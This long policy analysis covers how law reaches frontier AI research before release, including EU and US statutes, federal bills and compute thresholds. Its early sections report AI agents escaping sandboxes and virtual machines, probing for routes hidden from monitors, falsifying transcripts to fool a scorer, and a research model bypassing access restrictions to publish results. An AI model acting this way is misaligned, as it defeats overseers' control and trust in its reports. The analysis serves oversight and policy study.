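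OpenAI also removed live internet access from frontier training. It replaced that access with what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages and applications on which models can practise browsing. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* says that Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models. These changes took time and money, but nobody had to decide which scientific questions were too dangerous to ask. A law could require the same changes of every frontier laboratory, and an inspector could test whether the connection was closed.

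However, OpenAI had already cut its training environment off from the internet when the model escaped on 20 September, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It then paused frontier training until 1 October to strengthen the barrier. So isolating the environment had failed at least once before OpenAI recommended it to others in October.

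During that pause OpenAI used its best hacking models to test the new defences. The research environment still had a few outside connections for tasks such as keeping logs and checking identities, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them that gave limited internet access. They also found ways out of the virtual machines meant to hold them. But they found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding it from OpenAI's monitors. So the barrier was better than in July, but it relied partly on monitoring. Singh reports that METR and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses in October.

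In November, OpenAI wrote that the attack on Hugging Face "showed why we should not rely on sandboxing alone". It now monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools. It has also changed its training to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping, or for distrusting instructions from agents without the authority to give them. These measures concern the content of an experiment, and a rule limited to network connections would not require them.

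Olson, in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard*, expects barriers to become less reliable as models improve, for much the same reason as MacCarthy and Beier. She compares the model to a prisoner who specialises in picking locks, and thinks OpenAI probably should not build systems with advanced hacking skills if it cannot contain them. Her argument depends on whether attack or defence improves faster. OpenAI's autumn results show that the same hacking skills can strengthen the defence, but a defender has to find nearly every serious flaw because an escaping model needs only one usable route.

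Offline training also leaves part of the research process online. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports OpenAI's view that models do not need live internet for training or "most evaluation", which implies that some tests do need it. Access has to widen further when employees start using a model for practical work, because a model that can't reach any code or data isn't much use to them. So once internal deployment begins, OpenAI relies more on the model's reliability and on limits to its permissions.

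Rules on the research environment would address much of what went wrong in July, and they require much less scientific judgement than approving a line of research. But they count as experiment oversight, and registering chips and cloud customers would not have put any of them in place.

### Research done by AI systems

Internal use has produced fewer public incidents than testing, but one of them involved an AI system doing AI research. OpenAI describes an unreleased model that worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model invented a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service. But the benchmark's instructions ask for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model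 got past the restrictions on outside access and posted them there.

The episode did little harm, and the conflicting instructions help to explain it. But it illustrates, on a small scale, the main worries about automated research. An AI system improved a training method, then broke out of its restrictions to publish the improvement, while training a model far too small to reach any compute threshold. If the method had been commercially or militarily sensitive, OpenAI could not have undone the disclosure.

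OpenAI later took the model out of internal use while it built new safeguards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the company for doing so and publishing a candid account, but objects to its plan to keep watching for escape attempts as models get better at escaping. He would rather fix the tendency that produces the attempts. This is a fair objection to monitoring as a permanent solution, but a laboratory that uses such models has to monitor them in the meantime.

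Outsiders cannot easily measure how much research AI systems now do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic was assessing its own work and used its own models to produce the ratings, so the 26% figure should not be taken as precise. The share probably did rise, since the estimated increase is very large.

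Claude's larger share of the work doesn't translate directly into faster progress, because Claude may lead the tasks that are easiest to delegate and its experiments still have to wait for chips. ABC News reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but comparing two dates doesn't establish a sustained doubling or show that automation caused the increase. The runaway improvement that Amodei's waiting period is meant to prevent is still a forecast, whereas research agents have already exceeded their permissions.

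METR's staff had to hand most of the reading in their investigation to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The investigators caught these mistakes but expect they missed others. They say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help. People who oversee automated research will face the same choice between checking only a small part of it and trusting AI systems to check the rest.

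### Misuse of released models

Oversight of experiments would do little to stop customers from using a finished model to commit crimes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. The criminal sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000. Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used the same product against about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work.

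These cases are old for this field and involved much weaker models than those of 2026, and the account comes from the company that sold the product, but they are still serious. The criminals deliberately chose their victims and tried to profit from them, whereas Hugging Face itself was largely incidental to the agents' goal in the July attack.

A reviewer who examined the original training run could perhaps have predicted that the model would be useful for hacking, but not who would buy access to it. Anthropic discovered both campaigns by monitoring how customers used its service, and banned the accounts. Release oversight can require such monitoring, along with identity checks on customers who ask for dangerous capabilities.

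A company can't monitor users in this way once it has published a model's weights. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. Reviewing experiments at a few American laboratories would not keep such a model away from criminals if a laboratory elsewhere published it.

Release oversight also depends on the kind of tests that led to the July incident. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out which safeguards its models would need once customers could use them. A regulator who banned hacking tests would prevent a repeat, but would then have to decide on each new model's release without knowing how well it could hack.

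## What present law covers between training and release

The European Union's AI Act and the frontier-AI laws of California and New York apply to parts of the period between training and release, mainly by requiring developers to assess their own risks and report serious incidents. None of them requires a developer to get official approval before an experiment. How much they cover depends on a few definitions, especially what counts as putting an AI system "into service" or using a model "extensively" inside a company.

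### The research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act follows European product-safety law, in which a maker's duties usually begin when it sells a product or puts it to use. Article 2 therefore excludes most research done before that point.

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes this exclusion narrow. Kwon and Casper think it covers systems such as model organisms, which safety researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. In their view, it doesn't cover a system that speeds up work on a commercial model, because that work is product development.

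Article 2(8) is broader and excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The company in the earlier example could run its trial experiments, reinforcement learning and hacking tests under this exclusion, as long as nobody had started selling the model or using it for real work. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI's July test would be hard to fit into that definition because it reached real companies by accident.

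These exclusions fit awkwardly with the Act's rules for the largest general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or of learning that it will. The 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP run would cross that threshold about 42% of the way through, though its planners would know long before. The developer then has to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a duty that took effect in August 2025. Yet under Article 2(1), the Act applies to a general-purpose model only when a provider places it on the Union market. If a company trains a model above the threshold and never sells it, the company's duties depend on what "placing on the market" means.

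### Whether a developer's own use counts

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and that Anthropic used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally while still training the model. He considers it an open question whether the Act covers such use, and answers with a qualified yes.

His argument starts with Article 3(11), which defines putting a system into service as supplying it to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". A laboratory that gives staff in a European office an AI coding agent has arguably supplied the agent for its own use. The Act's definition of an AI system does not require the user to be an outsider, and the Act applies to both foreign and European providers.

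The Act covers general-purpose models only once they are on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use nearly always involves such a system, since staff have to connect the model to tools and servers. Pistillo adds that the Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market.

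A laboratory that wanted to avoid coverage could argue that the Act never expressly mentions internal deployment, whereas California's legislators did so when they wanted to cover it. Recital 97 also exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The laboratory could claim that an agent running training experiments is not essential to any product it currently sells. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which weakens this argument for frontier models.

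The laboratory could also invoke Article 2(8), arguing that its agent is helping to develop the next model, which is not yet on the market. Pistillo would draw the line at internal deployment, so the Act would not cover work on a model before staff begin using it, but would cover a model in use unless the exclusion for scientific research applies. The Act could then cover an agent but not the model it is helping to build.

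Where an agent is used may matter more than any of this. Nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union", and a research agent that serves only staff in San Francisco may fall outside the Act. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, but it would be a stretch to treat every European sale of a model as use of the output of the agents that helped build it. The argument for coverage is therefore good for frontier models used in European offices, but much weaker for automated research done entirely in America.

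### What the code of practice adds

The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security comes closer to overseeing experiments than the Act does. Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before sale. Under Measure 4.2, they proceed with development only if they have determined that those risks are acceptable.

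The developer itself carries out this check before further training. Measure 4.1 lets signatories define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, and no official has to agree before a run starts. Kwon and Casper warn that a developer could describe its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

The code lists the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, according to Pistillo. The developer's report on a model must describe any use of that model in developing or evaluating other models. It must also outline how the developer expects to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. A regulator would learn far more about a laboratory's research from these reports than from the number of chips it has.

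However, developers owe these detailed reports only when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect the regulator to receive mainly a high-level description of the developer's procedures. Signatories must still report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, at any stage of a model's life. But the code applies only to models that the Act already covers. Most of the agents in July's attack were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a signatory's duty to report such an attack is uncertain. The duty would be clearer for the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

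### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers had to start registering in November. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law would cover the training run in the example.

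Both laws define deployment as giving a model to a third party, but they address internal use separately. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must review those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, they must also send officials a confidential summary of the risks of internal use.

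Kwon and Casper point out that neither statute defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A model that runs training experiments every night for ten researchers has very few users, but it may influence future models more than a chatbot that the whole company uses to draft emails. A developer that wants to avoid the review can choose the definition that suits it.

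New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California's gives them 15 days, though both shorten this to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also makes large developers register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, so officials know whom to ask. California has no register, but it protects employees responsible for safety who report their concerns. Neither law requires an independent audit, so officials mostly have to trust the quarterly summaries.

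SB 53 would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious known incident of 2026. Under the law, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of the July agents falsified their transcripts to fool an automatic scorer. That may or may not qualify, and the developer makes the initial judgement.

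Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier-safety bill shortly before the June draft of a federal law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors of the later federal bill describe Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to SB 53 and RAISE, and list it among the laws that their rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reports would affect. None of these rules includes a power to approve research.

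The Trump administration has tried to stop states from writing such laws. In a December 2025 executive order, it told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. But the main federal attempts to override them so far have been that order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute" (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Political pressure has been more effective. Utah's HB 286, which had a similar combination of compute and revenue triggers, failed after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the bill's author plans to bring it back.

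### The federal bills and the White House Accord

In early December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The bill that would reach furthest into research is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July.

It also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the past three years. Such a developer could not develop, release or operate a frontier model without registering with the Commerce Department. This resembles a licence, but the company would only have to provide its identity, ownership and contact details. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent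 $1 billion.

The other duties would have more effect. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it, and report every three months on the risks of internal use. Any frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The definition of such an incident includes loss of control even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered July's attack.

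Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. Its assessors would have access to the company's staff, systems and unedited records, and would report to the government at least every six months. They would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough that the benefits of its models outweighed the catastrophic risks. Their assessment would cover internal use as well as release, but they could only recommend changes and would not approve individual experiments.

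The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on new findings (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

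This would let the Secretary stop experiments, but research could go ahead without permission until the Secretary acted. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent risk that the model would materially contribute to a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. July's attack caused nothing on that scale, so a similar one would justify an order only if officials could show that something much worse was imminent. Amodei's outline would let an agency stop a run without such a finding.

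The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect against improvised restrictions like those of June 2026, because officials would have to give written reasons and defend them in court.

The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover dangerous models that better methods had made possible to train with less compute.

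The FRONTIER Act has not left committee, and its sponsors are rewriting it. The original text would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) find it unclear what kind of AI law the party will pursue.

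The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is narrower. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it in June, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee. The Commerce Department would decide which models it covers, using capability or other thresholds. Developers would have seven days to report certain events and abilities, such as attempts to evade oversight or steal model weights, and could face penalties of up to $2 million a day. They would also have to report near misses, in which only luck or someone else's actions prevented an incident.

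Moran's bill exempts bad behaviour from reporting if it occurs solely because a test was designed to provoke it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in production. Without this exemption, laboratories would have to report the results of ordinary safety tests. The exemption probably would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because the test was not designed to provoke it.

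The bill is less helpful on automated research. It would require a developer to report a model's ability to greatly speed up or automate AI research only if the model showed that ability "when unprompted" and the developer believed the consequences could be serious. But staff normally prompt a model to do research. For the NanoGPT speedrun, OpenAI might have had to report that its model got around the restrictions on outside access, but not that it could do the research.

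President Trump called the White House Accord of 29 September "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports, but it imposes no legal duties. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with him. The company leaders agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor under the accord might find a badly designed test, but the company could ignore the finding.

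### Gaps that remain in the law

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the regulation of internal deployment: unclear scope, assessments that go out of date, and regulators' lack of information. California and New York had already passed their laws, and the main attempts since then to close these gaps are still bills.

The scope of the European rules remains disputed, and the state laws don't define "extensively". The FRONTIER Act would resolve much of this uncertainty in the United States by requiring developers to assess risk when they decide whether to use a model internally at all. Developers would still have to decide when a model had moved from testing to use, and Kwon and Casper think this shift may happen gradually, with no clear date.

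That gradual change also makes assessments outdated. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on private code and connecting it to other agents. Each change may look minor, but by March the model can do things nobody assessed. SB 53 and RAISE let the developer decide which changes are big enough to disclose, and a quarterly summary may arrive after the model has changed again.

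The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to issue a new report within seven days of concluding that new capabilities or material changes had invalidated their last one. This would be a large improvement, though only for the very largest developers. The bill's separate definition of a "substantial modification" concerns changes in how a developer releases a model, so private retraining would not trigger a new public report.

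Regulators also lack information because they often need to know that a model exists before they can ask about it. Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with an older federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would let officials demand code and model weights, but they might have no reason to do so if a company used its model only internally. New York's register will show officials which companies to ask, but not which models those companies run. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would have access to systems and staff, which would do more to close this gap than another written summary.

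*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds that companies don't have to disclose most information about how far they have automated their research. It recommends that Congress require companies to be transparent about incidents and how they manage the risks, but leave publication of scientific and technical details voluntary. This division is sensible because a regulator can find out whether a laboratory monitors its research agents without making it publish the methods those agents discover.

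### Regulating the company

Unlike compute thresholds, which apply to a model, revenue and spending triggers apply to a company. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to large investments in AI research spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". A university group would not have to hire auditors, and officials can check a company's revenue more easily than they can judge how dangerous an experiment is.

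The best reason to regulate the company is that many failures have causes beyond any one model or experiment. The July attack, for example, followed problems in training, monitoring and communication between staff, and a rule on a single training run might have covered only the training problems. A duty on OpenAI as a company could cover its monitoring, its test environments and how its managers handle warnings, without officials having to predict which experiment would go wrong.

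Revenue is a weak test because it measures sales rather than danger. Suppose investors give a new laboratory $20 billion, and it spends the money on frontier research without selling anything. Its models could be as capable as OpenAI's, but with no revenue it would escape the heaviest duties in California and New York. It would also escape them under the FRONTIER Act, because a "large" developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending conditions. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and obey emergency orders. Congress could fix much of this by letting high spending alone trigger the duties.

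These laws also cover less of a company's activity than their triggers suggest. They apply only once a developer trains a frontier model, and most of the duties they impose concern risks from frontier models. SB 53 would usually not cover a small algorithmic experiment, even at a company with billions in revenue. Company-based regulation could cover such work, but legislators would have to write duties that apply to all of a company's research.

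The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Probably" marks an inference, and none of the entries includes official approval before an experiment.

| Law or agreement | Trigger | Experiment | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Sale or putting into service; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Mostly excluded before sale or use | Disputed | Yes |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signing; a model with systemic risk that the Act covers | Developer's own risk assessment | Risk assessment and incident reports, if the Act applies | Detailed report on the model |
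| California SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties above $500 million revenue | Reports of some incidents | Risk assessment; quarterly summaries | Public report |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, with a link to New York | Registration; reports of some incidents | As in California | Public report |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed in 2026) | Probably similar to California | Probably reports of some incidents | Probably risk assessment | Probably a public report |
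| FRONTIER Act (bill in committee) | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties at higher revenue and spending | Registration; incident reports; emergency suspension | Quarterly reports; audits; emergency suspension | Public report; emergency suspension |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill in committee) | Thresholds that the Commerce Department would set | Reports within seven days, except for some test results | Reports within seven days | Reports within seven days |
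| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signing, by six companies | General internal controls and outside audit | The same | The same |

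## How much computing power consequential research needs

The frontier AI laws of California and New York apply above 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and Europe's rules for the largest models apply above 10²⁵. Thresholds like these cover a line of research only if it needs that much compute. A register of large clusters also misses experiments that use only a few chips, because they look like any other small job.

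### A month on eight chips

Nvidia's H100 chips commonly come in servers of eight, and a university department or a start-up can afford to rent one. If a group runs such a server for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and achieves 40% of its peak speed, the total is:

8 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 8 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 12,000 times less than the 10²⁶ threshold, which the server would take about a thousand years to reach. Denain and Wu assume that a closely related chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the month would cost roughly $9,000 to $17,000. Even the American limit on remote access for Chinese companies allows nearly a hundred times as many chips as the server has.

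### The cost of 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on what such a group could discover. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He chose these models because their developers had published so much about how they were trained.

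For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including comparison runs. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips used. The last column below converts some of his totals into time on the eight-chip server.

| Innovation | What it does | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
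| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the step that relates tokens to one another | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 days |
| Grouped-query attention (2023) | Reduces the memory a model needs to produce text | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 7 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Set the best balance of model size and data | 1.05 × 10²³ | Just over a year |
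| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10²³ | Nearly four years |

Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

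Both caps are far stricter than any threshold in current law. Multi-token prediction, the most compute-intensive innovation in the catalogue, used 1/26 of the compute allowed under the European threshold. The experiments for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of that threshold.

Nine of the innovations took almost no compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and a brief test shows whether they work. Some of those tests still needed many chips. ZeRO, which avoids storing duplicate information on every chip, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Most of the innovations that exceeded the eight-chip cap are ways of spreading training over many chips, so a researcher with only eight would have had little use for them.

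Among innovations that took appreciable compute, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and the speed of the hardware by about 2.1, while the computing speed that a dollar buys grew by only 1.3. If these trends last until 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Its compute would still be a tenth of the European threshold, which it would reach in about 2030.

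These totals cover only successful, published experiments. They leave out failed trials, later tests at larger scale and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret, so the research used more compute than the totals show. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to economise, and Barnett expects they could have used less. He found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. He also left out reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, which is now a large part of frontier research.

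### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett's catalogue gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, measure each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for equal performance

A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute to match the old one. An advance is compute-independent if it gives similar gains at every scale. A compute-dependent advance helps large models a great deal but does little for small ones, or even makes them worse.

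From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. They class both as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent refinements, one that helps a model keep track of word order and one that helps keep its training stable, gave gains of about 1.7 each.

Drawing on this work, which he co-wrote, Josephson (2025) estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. He says that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate these advances. If he is right, controls on chips would slow the most valuable research, though many smaller improvements would continue.

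Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments, which trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, support this only weakly. Two compute-dependent methods multiplied efficiency by 0.67 and 0.52 in the smaller model and by 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger one. The better results in the larger model fit the theory, but neither method improved efficiency at either size. One of them, multi-query attention, mainly makes a finished model run faster, which the experiments did not measure. The combined gain from three compute-independent methods fell from a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one, so their benefit also varied with scale.

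Better evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the team removed innovations from a small transformer, they could account for a gain of less than 10. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with scale. It was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

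352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The factor of 352 is the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer. The factor of 3.7 comes from the Chinchilla balance of model size and data, and the factor of 2.6 from innovations whose gains don't depend on scale. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues infer that companies with the most compute have benefited most from better methods. They also warn that limits on compute could hinder discovery, because a method that would greatly improve a large model may show little benefit in a small test.

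The figure of 352 is very uncertain, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters and the extrapolation for the LSTM covers about five orders of magnitude. They also ran no experiments on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used small-scale experiments to compare the gain from replacing GPT-2's design with a recent open model's and the gain from replacing the web text of 2019 with a much larger and better filtered collection. Data contributed more, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less throughout those years.

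### Finding an idea and proving it

Critics of Josephson's argument reply that the largest advances he cites all began in tiny experiments. The eight-chip server could complete the training in the original transformer paper in 3.5 hours. Mixture of experts and multi-query attention started with experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take the server less than an hour. Sanderson and colleagues themselves accept that researchers may first identify a compute-dependent advance at small scale.

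Both sides can be right, because finding an idea is different from proving that it works at scale. A promising result in a small model is enough to find an idea, but a laboratory has to be confident that the gain will hold in a model thousands of times larger before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

How much compute that proof takes depends on how predictable the gain is. If the gain grows steadily, researchers can train several small models, fit a curve and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. An engineer can calculate the memory saving from multi-query attention without training anything. But extrapolation sometimes fails. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't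 look good at large scale".

The researcher Tom Davidson argues that laboratories can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can get. This explains well why large laboratories keep their lead, but it doesn't help a regulator who relies on thresholds. A month on 200 H100s comes to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the European threshold. A strict cap on chips would therefore make ideas harder to prove, but present thresholds usually cover neither the work that discovers an idea nor the work that proves it.

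A laboratory's research as a whole is much easier to notice. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs, compared it with reported spending, and concluded that most of the money went to other work. Even MiniMax, which spent $141 million over a year, could have rented 5,000 to 11,000 chips around the clock at the prices above. In 2026 OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute for all purposes, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

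Oversight of cloud providers can therefore identify the companies with large research programmes, but not which of their trials matter. It works less well for companies that copy the leaders because, as Denain and Wu point out, a competitor who learns which methods work can skip much of the experimentation. MiniMax's larger share of spending on final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence is inconclusive.

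### Fine-tuning and distillation

Researchers can avoid most of the compute by starting with a model that somebody else has trained. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model some further training, often to teach it a particular skill. For an open model with 20 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of new text, the usual approximation gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The eight-chip server would finish in about an hour. Researchers used this kind of fine-tuning to strip the safety features from Llama 2 Chat for $200. Fine-tuning can also add capability. A 2023 review listed by Epoch AI found that individual techniques applied after pre-training usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. That finding is old, and frontier laboratories now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, so research after pre-training can now require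 a lot of compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. A regulator who counts only the compute used to train the smaller model will miss the large training run that produced the original. The developer may not need the larger model's weights. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

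Good open models also become available soon after the frontier advances. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects any frontier capability to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. Anyone who fine-tunes such a model benefits from a large training run without carrying one out. A regulator could have examined that run at the time, but once the developer has published the weights, controls on large data centres don't affect what people do with eight chips, so the decision to publish matters more.

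### How quickly thresholds erode

A capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP gets cheaper as methods and data improve. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

C = 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

Barnett uses a threefold annual improvement, a common estimate for pre-training. At that rate, the capability would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, barely above the European threshold. In 2026, *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, including improvements made after pre-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and fiftyfold.

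| Annual improvement | Compute needed after two years | Time until the requirement falls below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

At the fastest of these rates, the eight-chip server could reproduce the capability in about five months. At the tenfold rate, it would take ten years, but 800 chips could do it in about five weeks.

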